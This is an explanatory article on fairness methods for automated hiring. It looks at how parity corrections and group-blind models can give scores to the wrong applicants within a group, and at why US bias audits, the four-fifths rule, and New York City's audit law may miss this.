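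For yes-or-no decisions, however, the best blind rule can avoid treating members of the same group inconsistently if it only adds acceptances or only removes them. Otherwise, some people lose a place while others in their group with lower predicted chances gain one.

The order can depend on the cutoff, because $\kappa$ can change with it. In the example, a person with a $\Delta$ of 1.2 and a predicted chance of 0.6 fails when $c$ is 0.5. If raising $c$ to 0.55 reduced $\kappa$ to 0.02, the person would need only 0.574 and would pass. Divol and Gaucher show that there are cases where someone fails a lenient selection but passes a stricter one. In those cases, no single set of scores gives the best blind decisions at every cutoff.

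How much accuracy a blind model loses depends on how well the features predict group. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) traces this loss to errors in predicting group membership and finds that a very strict fairness requirement can leave a blind classifier with no useful predictive ability. Generali Lince and colleagues, however, developed a blind method that came close to the results of group-aware methods on two datasets, one of which covered 20,649 law students, with race as the protected attribute. Even when their accuracy is similar, the two kinds of method may treat the same person differently.

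### A rule that its own authors reject

Chzhen and Schreuder (2020) had earlier constructed a blind rule that satisfies parity exactly, in *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity*. Simple models often cannot do this. If every feature follows a bell curve and varies more among men than among women, any weighted sum of the features also varies more among men, so a model that scores people with such a sum can satisfy parity only by giving everyone the same score.

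The rule first treats each person as a member of the group in which that person's features are more common. If 3% of women and 1% of men have a certain combination of features, the rule treats everyone with that combination as a woman, including the men. It then ranks people within these two presumed groups and averages the scores at each rank.

The ranking gives more weight to combinations that are much more common in one group. In this example, only the difference of two percentage points counts, because the remaining 1% of each group receives the same scores and so cannot create a gap. This weighting lets the rule reach parity even though it puts some people in the wrong group.

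The rule's average squared change from the best unconstrained blind prediction is also the same for women and men, so neither group loses more accuracy than the other. Chzhen and Schreuder nevertheless argue that the rule is unsuitable for real use, because a member of a disadvantaged group who resembles the majority receives the majority's correction, which may lower an already unfair score. They conclude that the rule does not match an intuitive understanding of fairness. They blame the ban on using group membership and propose allowing a separate rule for each group.

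### When is it right to reorder people?

Reordering people within a group can make sense, but only if there is bias within groups, as Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) prove in *Reranking individuals*. If bias instead lowers every woman's predicted chance by 10%, a cutoff of 0.45 for women has the same effect as one of 0.5 for men, so no one's place within their group needs to change.

Applicant A, by contrast, lost points for a career gap that B and C do not have, so a fair correction has to move A past them. If career gaps are more common among women, a blind model can use them as a proxy for gender and raise A's score relative to B and C, which separate cutoffs would never do. This is the best argument for letting a blind model reorder people, and it works when the proxy is also the cause of the bias.

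The training objective rewards any feature that helps distinguish the groups, whether that is a career gap or hair length. Lipton and colleagues warn that developers therefore have an incentive to add features that predict group but not job performance. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) considers how such methods affect people's incentives and concludes that they could amplify the injustices they are meant to correct. For instance, if long hair raises a person's score, women have a reason to conform to a stereotype.

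### Why US employers cannot simply adjust scores by group

The US government once used a form of rank adjustment in hiring. The US Employment Service used a set of ability tests, the General Aptitude Test Battery, when referring job seekers to employers. During the 1980s, many of its offices reported a person's result as a percentile within their own racial or ethnic group. If they had done the same for gender, C's 60 would have become the highest percentile among the women, and D's 60 the lowest among the men.

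The Department of Labor supported this practice and the Department of Justice opposed it. *Issues in Equity and Law*, from the National Academies Press, describes how they came to disagree about whether it was legal and fair.

Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The ban is section 703(l) of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. It forbids employers to change applicants' results on employment-related tests, or to apply "different cutoff scores", because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, 2011 edition). *Title VII* (Blakely, 2015) traces the ban's development from the older rules on employment tests in section 703(h).

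This wording covers both the rank adjustment and separate cutoffs, with no exception for adjustments that help a disadvantaged group. It does not mention age or disability, which other laws cover. It applies only to "employment related tests", so its effect on a score computed from a CV depends on whether a court considers that score a test.

Title VII also distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional and includes the deliberate use of proxies. Disparate impact comes from a neutral practice that harms a protected group without sufficient justification. An employer that tries to reduce disparate impact by considering group membership risks committing disparate treatment.

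The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned this conflict. New Haven, Connecticut, had discarded the results of promotion exams for firefighters because the higher-scoring candidates were white. According to the official summary of the decision, this was an explicit decision based on race, which the law prohibits without some other justification, and fear of a lawsuit did not justify it. An employer may discriminate intentionally to avoid a disparate impact only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for that impact. The vote was five to four, with Justice Ginsburg writing the dissent.

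New Haven had acted after seeing the results. Lipton and colleagues think blind methods fit the ruling better, because developers use group membership to design the test, not to judge candidates. But they warn that a blind model can still amount to disparate treatment. If the other features completely reveal group membership, the model can reproduce any group-specific rule without receiving the group as an input. They argue that such a model should be no less legally suspect than one that uses group membership openly.

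Hou and Zhang cite a legal restriction outside hiring, the Supreme Court's ban on using race in college admissions, as another reason to study blind methods.

### Is open adjustment fairer or discriminatory?

Lipton and colleagues argue that, legal questions aside, open adjustment treats individuals better. Separate cutoffs preserve the ranking within each group, and an employer can set them so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a place. They are also easier to understand, so policymakers can debate whether women should need a 60 and men a 70 much more easily than the weight of a penalty in a training objective. Separate cutoffs also leave the underlying predictions intact. Once a blind method has changed them, it is no longer clear what they estimate.

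The main objection is that open adjustment treats people differently because of their group. C and D both scored 60 on the same test, yet C then receives 20 points more than D. D did not cause the bias against women and may have had disadvantages of his own that the adjustment ignores. Section 703(l) protects him from this treatment. Lipton and colleagues accept that such adjustments can themselves discriminate in some settings. They point to Asian students in the United States, who are over-represented in higher education and also face discrimination there. A rule that equalised admission rates would reduce their numbers further.

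Supporters of adjustment can reply that equal scores do not show equal merit if the test is biased. In the example, C's fair score is 60 and D's is 50, so treating them alike would be unfair to C. This reply depends on evidence that the particular test is biased. A difference in average scores is not enough, because the groups' fair scores may also differ.

Even with good evidence that the test is biased, adjusting scores by group is imprecise. A lost 30 points to bias and B lost none, but both gain 10. The objection is sound on this point, but it doesn't favour a blind model trained for parity, which also adjusts scores by group, using an estimate of each person's group. Divol and Gaucher call this indirect disparate treatment. An employer that knew career gaps were the cause could instead restore the lost points to everyone with a gap, women and men alike.

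## How do misassigned scores change who is hired?

Suppose the employer of the six applicants has two jobs and gives them to the two highest scorers.

| Scores used | People hired | Women and men hired | Average fair score of the hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | E and F | 0 and 2 | 65 |
| Adjusted, keeping each group's order | C and F | 1 and 1 | 65 |
| Fair | A and F | 1 and 1 | 70 |

The adjustment gives C the job that would have gone to E. The hires are now perfectly balanced by gender, but the employer still rejects A, who deserves one of the jobs. The hires are also no better on average than before, because C and E both have a fair score of 60.

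There are nine ways to hire one woman and one man from this group. All nine satisfy demographic parity, but only one results in hiring A and F.

### What the employer loses

With many applicants, the harm to the employer depends on how closely the assigned scores follow the fair ones. Suppose the two scores are jointly normal with correlation $r$, and each is measured in standard deviations from its average. Then people with an assigned score of $s$ have an average fair score of $rs$.

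An employer that hires the top share $p$ takes everyone above some cutoff $z$. The average assigned score of these people is $\varphi(z)/p$, where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff. Their average fair score is therefore

$$r \times \frac{\varphi(z)}{p}.$$

For the top 10%, $z$ is 1.28 and $\varphi(z)$ is 0.1755, so the hires average $1.755\,r$ standard deviations above the mean. The next table applies this to 1,000 applicants for 100 jobs, with fair scores that have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The last column follows from the same assumptions.

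| Correlation $r$ | Hires' average, in standard deviations above the mean | Hires' average fair score | Hires who are truly in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.755 | 77.6 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 1.58 | 75.8 | About 69 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 68.8 | About 32 |
| 0 | 0 | 60 | About 10 |

When $r=0$, hiring by score is no better than hiring at random. A more selective employer can lose more from misassigned scores, because the multiplier rises from 1.755 for the top 10% to 2.665 for the top 1%.

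If the employer hires the top 10% of women and the top 10% of men, the selection rates are equal in every row, so parity gives no information about $r$.

### What the person passed over loses

The loss to applicants grows faster than the loss to the employer. At $r=0.9$, the employer still gets nine-tenths of the benefit of perfect selection, but 31 of the 100 people who should have been hired are not. At $r=0.5$, the employer gets half the benefit, and 68 of the 100 are not hired.

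The two losses differ because many applicants have fair scores close to the cutoff. Small errors can change which of them are hired, but the employer loses little from these swaps. At $r=0.9$, the people wrongly passed over have an average fair score of about 75, and those hired in their place average about 70.

When the margin is this small, a reasonable assessor might have preferred the other candidate, so the person who loses the job arguably has little to complain about. This argument is much weaker at $r=0.5$, where the averages are about 77 and 64.

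The employer also spreads its loss over 100 hires, while each person passed over loses a job. If several employers buy the same model, its errors can keep the same person from being hired by any of them. An employer is unlikely to discover such errors, because it sees how C performs but never how A would have performed.

### Parity with the wrong members of a group

The correlation can also differ between groups. Suppose the 1,000 applicants are 500 women and 500 men with the same distribution of fair scores, and the employer hires the 50 highest scorers from each group. If $r$ is 1 for men and 0 for women, the men hired have an average fair score of 77.6 and the women 60. All 100 hires together average 68.8, the same as if $r$ were 0.5 for everyone. But an employer that compared the men and women it hired would conclude that women do the job less well, although the female applicants were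 as good as the male ones.

*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes an employer who chooses men carefully and women at random and still satisfies parity. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), an early and influential paper on fair classification, describes this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. An organisation might deliberately choose unqualified members of a group to justify discriminating against the group later, or do the same damage unintentionally by choosing members at random.

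Dwork and colleagues mention an example from hiring that they learned of through a private communication. Auditors checked that certain firms interviewed enough minority candidates, but the firms took less care to invite the best ones. As a result, the minority candidates who could have competed for the job might never get an interview.

Another example from Dwork and colleagues involves no carelessness or ill will. Suppose the most talented members of one group tend to study engineering and the less talented study finance, while the reverse is true in the rest of the population. An organisation that looks for talent among people with a finance background will choose the wrong members of the first group, even if it selects both groups at the same rate. They point out that this error comes from ignoring group membership. A group-blind model could make the same error.

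Parity for a group also doesn't guarantee parity for smaller groups within it. With the adjusted scores, the employer with six applicants hires one of the three women and one of the three men, but nobody with a career gap.

### A test on synthetic CVs

Researchers can't measure how often this happens from real hiring data, which don't include everyone's fair score. Some instead use FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 synthetic CVs that Peña, Serna and colleagues (2023) describe in *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning*. Each CV combines a short biography from the web with invented details such as education, experience and languages. The unbiased score is a weighted sum of these details and the person's suitability for the job, plus a little random noise. A recruitment expert advised on the weights. To create gender-biased scores, the researchers penalized the women.

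Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, trained models on the biased scores of 19,200 of these CVs and tested them on the other 4,800. They set aside the unbiased scores to check who reached the top 100. The models took each biography as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers compared nine ways of producing embeddings, from older word-based methods to two commercial models from OpenAI.

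They also compared the original biographies with versions that left out names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender. A separate model could predict gender with at least 97% accuracy from the original biographies and the other CV details. Its accuracy was still between 75% and 80% without the explicit signs, because other words gave clues.

The next table shows the results for one of the embeddings, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. For the last row, the researchers also trained the model against an adversary whose task was to predict gender from the model's internal representation of each CV.

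| Version | KL divergence between men's and women's scores | Gender split of the top 100 | Right men found, of 49 | Right women found, of 51 | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 0.261 | 22:78 | 46 | 21 | 67 |
| Gender words removed | 0.025 | 48:52 | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Gender words removed, with adversary | 0.028 | 40:60 | 45 | 34 | 79 |

The paper reports percentages, and these counts follow from them. For example, the first model found 93.9% of the men and 41.2% of the women who belonged in the top 100, which fits 46 of 49 men and 21 of 51 women.

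Removing the gender words cut the KL divergence by 90% and brought the list close to an even split, but the number of people wrongly left out fell only from 33 to 27. The model selected 14 more of the women who belonged on the list and 8 fewer of the men who did.

The kind of mistake also changed. In the first list, 21 of the 22 women belonged there, because a woman needed outstanding qualifications to overcome the penalty. In the second, between 13 and 17 of the women did not belong, depending on whether the list had 48 women or 52, which is not given in the paper.

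The last row's 40 women and 60 men give a ratio of 0.67, below the common minimum of 0.8, while the second row's ratio is 0.92. But the last model correctly selected seven more men and one fewer woman than the second, or six more of the right people overall. An employer that chose the model with the more balanced gender split would choose the one that made more mistakes.

Removing the gender words increased the number of right people found with all nine embeddings. The gains ranged from 5 to 11, and the average rose from 66 to 74. However, the model whose scores for men and women matched most closely, with a KL divergence of 0.012, did not give the best list. Its list included 74 of the right people, while the list from the model with the highest divergence, 0.031, included 78. Differences of a few people in a list of 100 may be due to chance.

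### How much of this is the permutation problem?

In the first two rows of the table, training minimised only the error against the biased scores. The researchers used the KL divergence afterwards, to choose between models trained with different settings, so the experiment did not directly test a distribution-matching penalty. When making that choice, they gave the KL divergence four times as much weight in the second row as in the first, so part of the change between the rows may come from the choice of settings rather than the missing words.

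Ordinary prediction error causes misses too. An earlier study, *Addressing Bias in LLMs* by Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), gives an idea of how many. It also used FairCVdb but selected the top 500, and it included a model trained on the unbiased scores. The next table gives its results with BERT, a language model Google released in 2018.

| Training | KL divergence | Men and women in the top 500, % | Right people found, of 500 |
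|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased scores | 0.008 | 49 and 51 | 391 |
| Biased scores | 0.310 | 69 and 31 | 356 |
| Biased scores, gender words removed | 0.027 | 51 and 49 | 377 |
| Biased scores, with adversary | 0.042 | 54 and 46 | 415 |

Even with unbiased training scores, the model missed 109 of the 500 people it should have found. Bias in the scores added another 35 misses, so most of the misses in these experiments would probably have happened without bias.

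As in the later study, the more even list was less accurate. Removing gender words gave almost equal numbers of men and women, but the resulting model selected 38 fewer of the right people than the model with the adversary. The result was similar with RoBERTa, a related language model, which selected 365 of the right people with gender words removed and 400 with the adversary.

One possible reason is that the researchers removed not only pronouns but also other words that strongly influenced the biased model, including "psychology" and "engineering". Removing such words may have hidden a person's field of work, which counts towards the score. It is harder to explain why the model with the adversary did better than the one trained on unbiased scores. Peña and colleagues suggest that it relied more on the remaining information.

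FairCVdb is also an easy case if the penalty was the same for every woman, because an adjustment that keeps each group's order could then rank everyone correctly. A bias that affects only some women, like the one against applicant A, would be harder to correct.

None of these mistakes would be visible without the unbiased scores. *FairCVtest Demo* by Peña, Serna and colleagues (2020), an earlier demonstration with the same kind of data, trained a model on biased scores and photographs of applicants' faces. A method for removing gender information reduced the gap between men's and women's shares of the top 100 from 54 percentage points to zero. The paper reports only the gender split, so readers cannot tell how many of the 100 belonged on the list.

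### Methods with similar results select different people

When no fair scores exist, researchers can compare the decisions of several methods. If two methods have the same parity and accuracy but make different decisions about a person, at least one of those decisions is wrong by any single standard.

Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, compared five bias mitigation methods on five datasets, none of which concerns hiring. They trained an ordinary model, then applied each method and adjusted its settings so that all five had similar parity and accuracy. In each dataset, of the people whose decision at least one method changed, fewer than 9% had it changed by all five. In data on credit card customers, the share was below 2%.

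The low overlap in the credit dataset is weak evidence that the methods chose different people. One method changed only 0.42% of decisions there and another changed 18.41%, so the overlap could be at most about 2.3%. In the other four datasets, the overlap could have reached about 18% to 45%, so an overlap below 9% means that the methods did choose different people.

Krco and colleagues also trained each method ten times. The next table shows the results for the Adult census data, as percentages of everyone tested.

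| Method | Decisions changed in an average run | Decisions changed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cutoffs for each group | 8.57% | 8.49% |
| Reversing the least certain decisions | 11.17% | 11.17% |
| Adversary | 11.55% | 4.15% |
| Recoding the features to hide group | 11.66% | 2.40% |
| Repeated training with a fairness constraint | 18.89% | 0.06% |

The first two methods start from the finished model's scores and change almost the same decisions in every run. The others train a new model, and who benefits depends heavily on the run. With the last method, almost a fifth of people got a different decision in a typical run, but hardly anyone had their decision changed in all ten runs. More than 37% of its changes, such as rejecting a woman whom the original model had accepted, did not help parity.

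The methods also reached parity at different acceptance rates. In the Adult data, one method accepted about 17% of people and another about 9%. An employer with a fixed number of jobs could not use both sets of decisions unchanged. It would have to move the cutoffs, and the order of the scores would then determine who was hired.

Goethals and colleagues examined the order of scores within each gender in the Adult data. Separate cutoffs and the method that recodes features both reduced the gap in acceptance rates to half a percentage point. Separate cutoffs leave the original scores unchanged, and those scores had an AUC of 0.81 for women and 0.83 for men. After recoding, the AUC was 0.50 for women and 0.51 for men, so the order within each gender was essentially random. This corresponds to $r=0$ in the formula if recorded income is the standard.

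The recoding method reached parity in this test by accepting only 0.5% of people, compared with 16.7% for separate cutoffs. Almost any method has a small gap if it accepts almost nobody. In Dutch census data, the same method achieved perfect parity by accepting everyone. The researchers used default settings throughout, so tuning might have given better results. Someone who looked only at the gap would still have rated the method at least as highly as separate cutoffs in both datasets.

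To equalise error rates, another tested method calculates how many decisions to reverse in each group, then selects the people at random. Someone with a very high score can therefore lose a place while someone in the same group with a very low score gains one.

*Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of systems that warn universities about struggling students, also found large differences between methods. Three of the six methods it tested changed no predictions for at least one protected attribute, while another changed about a third of the 42,138 predictions. These methods reached different levels of fairness, so their disagreement is less surprising than the disagreement in the study by Krco and colleagues.

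### When the random seed decides

Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting values of a network's parameters. These choices are determined by a number called the seed, which has nothing to do with the applicants. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) trained ten models to predict high school students' performance, changing only the seed. The models mostly agreed. The researchers then applied a method that brings different groups' error rates closer together, as a standard similar to equalised odds requires. Afterwards the models still agreed about roughly half the students, but for 20% their predictions were split almost evenly.

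The usual measures did not show this. In a second dataset, from Brazil's college entrance exam, the gap in error rates fell from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. With two of the methods tested, scores became more consistent for half the people and much less consistent for the other half. A third method produced models that gave the same result for 90% of people, so a fairness constraint does not always have this effect.

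A fairness constraint can increase disagreement between models, even though it rules some of them out. Long and colleagues show this with a simple example. Before the constraint, one cutoff is the most accurate. The constraint rules it out and leaves two others, one on each side, that are equally accurate and equally fair. The objective gives no basis for choosing between them, but people who fall between the two cutoffs pass under one and fail under the other.

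They also prove that models can, in theory, disagree about everyone even if each model is equally accurate for all groups. For example, twenty models could each be wrong about a different 5% of every group, so that for each person one model is wrong and the others are right.

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, study large sets of equally accurate models and recommend deliberately searching them for the fairest, by measures such as parity. They also recommend identifying the people most exposed to arbitrary decisions. The search can find a model with a smaller gap between groups, but models with the same gap may still select different people.

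Long and colleagues propose averaging the scores of several models instead. With 30 models in the Brazilian data and 17 in the high school data, the averaged scores varied no more between seeds than those of the original models, and the gap in error rates stayed small. Averaging makes a person's score depend less on the random seed, but it cannot correct an error that all the models learned from the same labels. If every model gives A a low score because of the career gap, A's average score will also be low.

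## Would a bias audit notice?

A bias audit would probably not detect that scores had gone to the wrong people within a group. The usual audits compare how often members of each group are selected or receive a high score. These rates depend only on each group's score distribution, so rearranging the scores within a group does not change them. Other tests can detect misassignment, but they need more information than an ordinary audit collects.

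### The four-fifths rule

The best-known audit measure comes from guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. According to the EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010), the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest rate for any group. Adverse impact means that the selection process puts the group at a disadvantage.

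If an employer interviews 50 of 100 men and 39 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.39/0.50 = 0.78, just below the threshold. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on only a few people.

The ratio depends only on how many people the employer selects from each group. It is 1 for all nine ways of hiring one woman and one man from the six applicants, including the choice of B and D, who have the lowest fair scores. An employer with a ratio below 0.8 cannot legally raise it by adjusting test scores by group, so it might turn to a group-blind model. Such a model can reorder people without changing the ratio.

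Under the guidelines, an employer can validate a test by showing that its results correlate with job performance, which is a check on individual scores. But if the selection process as a whole has no adverse impact, the agencies usually do not expect the employer to validate its parts. A distribution-matching penalty that raises the ratio above four-fifths can therefore remove the usual reason to check whether the right people have the high scores.

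### New York City's scoring rate

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations for the audit.

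For a tool that selects people, the auditor compares selection rates. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score $m$ of all applicants and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median:

$$\text{scoring rate of group } g = \frac{\#\{i \in g : s_i > m\}}{n_g}.$$

Here $s_i$ is person $i$'s score and $n_g$ is the number of people in the group. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest group's rate. The auditor calculates these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them, such as Asian women.

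The six applicants' biased scores have a median of 60. No woman scores above it, but two of the three men do, so the women's impact ratio is 0. After group matching the median is still 60, one woman and one man score above it, and the ratio is 1. All three women have the wrong scores, but the fair scores would give the same ratio.

Whenever members of a group exchange scores, the median of all the scores stays the same, and so does the number of people in the group who score above it. Selection rates don't change either, whether the employer uses a cutoff or takes the top k.

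The rule includes an example of a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The scoring rate is 54.3% for men and 44.7% for women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.82. The applicants fall into 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. An auditor could shuffle the scores at random within each combination and publish the same summary. If all the scores were different, an average of 14 of the 168 applicants would keep their own score.

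The scoring rate can also miss differences between groups. Suppose four men score 40, 50, 80 and 90, and four women score 45, 55, 65 and 70. The median is 60, and two people in each group score above it, so the impact ratio is 1, but an employer that hires the top two scorers would hire only men.

The rule sets no minimum ratio for a tool. In the culture-fit example, the ratio for Asian women is 0.33, and the employer could still use the tool after publishing that figure. The required calculations are a minimum, so an auditor may add tests of individual scores. One respondent to the city's first draft objected that the audit equated bias with differences between groups and ignored whether the scores were valid (New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*).

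### The rules in 2026

The US government is moving away from the four-fifths rule. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department announced its opinion that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. OPM, the federal personnel office, then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to withdraw its guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan has gone to the White House for review.

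The withdrawal would not bind other agencies. The Labor Department's copy of the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) was still in the federal code (eCFR) a week after the opinion. The opinion also leaves Title VII unchanged and does not end private or state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Employers therefore still have reasons to calculate the ratio.

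According to the Justice Department, an employer can justify a selection method by showing that it is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. The opinion does not replace the guidelines with a stricter check on individual scores.

New York City began enforcing its bias audit law on 5 July 2023 and still requires the audits. But the audit categories come from a federal form, the EEO-1, on which large companies report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish the form, and on 8 December it voted two to one to end the reporting, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The city may now need to define the categories itself.

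The European Union's AI Act is broader. It classes systems used to recruit or select workers as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, examine their data for possible biases, keep technical records, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and make human oversight possible. Employers must assign people to oversee the systems and tell applicants when the systems are used. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027.

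The Act has no numerical test like the four-fifths rule. Its accuracy requirement could lead providers to check individual scores, but the check would have little value if they compared those scores with biased past ratings.

### Pooled figures can hide group differences

Group comparisons can also fail for a reason unrelated to misassignment. In 2026, Bommasani and colleagues published a study of a hiring tool in real use, which they summarise in Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*. They followed 3.4 million people who sent 4 million applications to 1,700 job postings at about 150 employers. One vendor's tool had labelled each application "recommend" or "do not recommend".

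The researchers found no adverse impact under the four-fifths rule when they pooled all the recommendations. But when they examined each position separately, 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for positions where the tool had an adverse impact on their group. If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group, 40,000 more of their applications would have advanced.

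An invented example shows how the figures can cancel out.

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Finance | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

Calculating the ratio separately for each position solves the aggregation problem here. It would not reveal misassignment, because people in the same group who apply for the same position can still have one another's scores. Both problems can occur under New York's rule, because it lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool.

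The drawback of separate figures is that each one rests on fewer people. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether four language models selected CVs evenly from different groups. They found statistically significant unevenness for an average of 3.7% of individual job postings. When they pooled the postings for each occupation, the figure rose to 30.7%. They attribute the rise to the larger samples, not to a change in how the models treated the groups.

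### Comparing the order before and after

To detect misassignment, an auditor has to follow individuals. The cheapest way is to compare the order of people within each group before and after a fairness correction. One measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

$$r_S = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between person $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of people in the group. It is 1 if the order stays the same, −1 if it reverses, and close to 0 on average if someone shuffles a large group at random. The auditor needs both sets of scores and each person's group, but no fair scores.

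The next table applies this test to the six applicants, alongside the audit measures and two tests that do need fair scores.

| Measure | Biased scores | After group matching | Fair scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio for women, from scoring rates | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Impact ratio for women, if the top two are hired | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Women's rank correlation with the biased scores | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
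| Women's rank correlation with the fair scores | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Right people among the top two | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The third row is misleading because the fair scores do worse on it than group matching. If the old order was biased, a high correlation with it doesn't show that the new scores are fair.

The comparison is still useful for finding corrections that reorder people without good reason. It would catch the method that recoded applicants' features and left the order within each gender essentially random in the Adult census data. When the order changes, the auditor can check whether the people who gained most share a likely proxy for gender, such as long hair, or a likely cause of bias, such as a career gap.

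### Asking experts to score a sample again

Only a separate assessment of the applicants can show whether the order is right. Experts could score a random sample without seeing the model's scores. The auditor would then calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores within each group, and the recall, which is the share of the experts' best candidates that the model also selected. Researchers using FairCVdb calculated recall from its unbiased scores.

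The size of the sample limits how much the auditor can learn. For scores that roughly follow bell curves, the standard error of a correlation $r$ estimated from $n$ people, meaning its typical sampling error, is about

$$\frac{1-r^2}{\sqrt{n-1}}.$$

With 100 people, the standard error of the estimated correlation is about 0.1 if the true correlation is near zero, and 0.075 if it is 0.5. An estimate of 0.5 is therefore compatible with true values from about 0.35 to 0.65. For the earlier employer with 1,000 applicants and 100 jobs, the hires' average fair score could then be from about 66 to 71.

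Comparing groups requires a larger sample. With 50 women and 50 men, the standard error can reach 0.14 for each group and 0.20 for the difference between them. A model could rank men noticeably more accurately than it ranks women without the test showing it clearly. Reducing each group's standard error to 0.05 when the correlation is near zero would take about 400 people per group.

Recall is harder to estimate because a random sample of 100 applicants includes only about ten who belong in the top tenth. If the model selects seven of those ten, the standard error is about 15 percentage points. The auditor could improve the estimate by sampling more of the likely candidates, but would still need to include people with low scores. If the experts reviewed only C and F, whom the model had selected, they would miss A.

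Experts also disagree with one another. For *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026), Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues had three members of their team independently rate how well freelancers fitted projects. Across 80 freelancer-project pairs, two raters agreed on whether the freelancer was suitable 81% of the time on average. Their average weighted kappa was 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

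Suppose two experts' scores have a correlation of 0.74, and their errors are independent and equally large. Even a perfect model's scores would then have a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.74} \approx 0.86$ with either expert's scores. Averaging three such experts' scores would raise this to about 0.95, but it would not remove a bias they shared. If all three marked A down for the career gap, the biased model would appear accurate.

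### Changing only the name or the grammar

Auditors can test a tool without paying experts by changing an irrelevant detail on a CV and checking whether the ranking changes. They do not need to know the fair score, because both versions of the CV should receive the same one. But they do need to run the tool on the altered CVs, so a list of past scores is not enough.

Seshadri and colleagues did this with names. They added names typical of Black women, Black men, White women and White men to otherwise identical CVs, and had models rank the CVs by how closely they matched 154 job postings. Their exclusion measure is the share of the top $n$ CVs that drop out after the change:

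$$\text{exclusion}_n = \frac{\#\{\text{top } n \text{ CVs ranked below } n \text{ after the change}\}}{n}.$$

On the synthetic CVs, an average of 45.75% of the top five dropped out after a change of gender or race. Exclusion was lower for longer lists but still above 12% for every model when the list had 100 places.

Most of this may not be discrimination. Replacing a name with another from the same group had a similar effect. With one model, replacing line breaks with spaces pushed 73% of the top-five CVs out of the top five. Many of the synthetic CVs were alike, so a tiny change in score could move a CV a long way in the ranking. Applicants could lose an interview because of formatting. If such losses are spread evenly across groups, an impact ratio will not show them.

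Sometimes the effect did have a direction. With the model mistral-embed, 63% of the top five dropped out when a man's name became a woman's, compared with 28% when a woman's name became a man's. A test of group shares can detect this imbalance, but it can rank models differently than a measure of exclusion does. Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 had the most uneven group shares on average but consistently had the lowest exclusion.

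Jouanneau and colleagues changed grammar instead of names. They created 669 "twins" of synthetic freelancer profiles in five languages, changing only signs of gender such as pronouns and the endings of job titles. They then ranked each version against the same competitors. The rank shift is the average number of places between the two versions, regardless of direction:

$$\text{rank shift} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big|R_j^{\text{masculine}} - R_j^{\text{feminine}}\big|.$$

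Here $R_j$ is a version's rank in comparison $j$, and $N$ is the number of comparisons. A separate measure of direction runs from −1, when the shifts consistently favour the masculine version, to 1, when they consistently favour the feminine one. The third column below shows the number of comparisons in which at least one version reached the top ten, and the share of those in which both did. All the results are for French profiles and full project descriptions.

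| Model | Rank shift | Both versions in the top ten | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (base) | 525 | 20% | −0.99 |
| Arctic Embed (m) | 162 | 62% | −0.03 |
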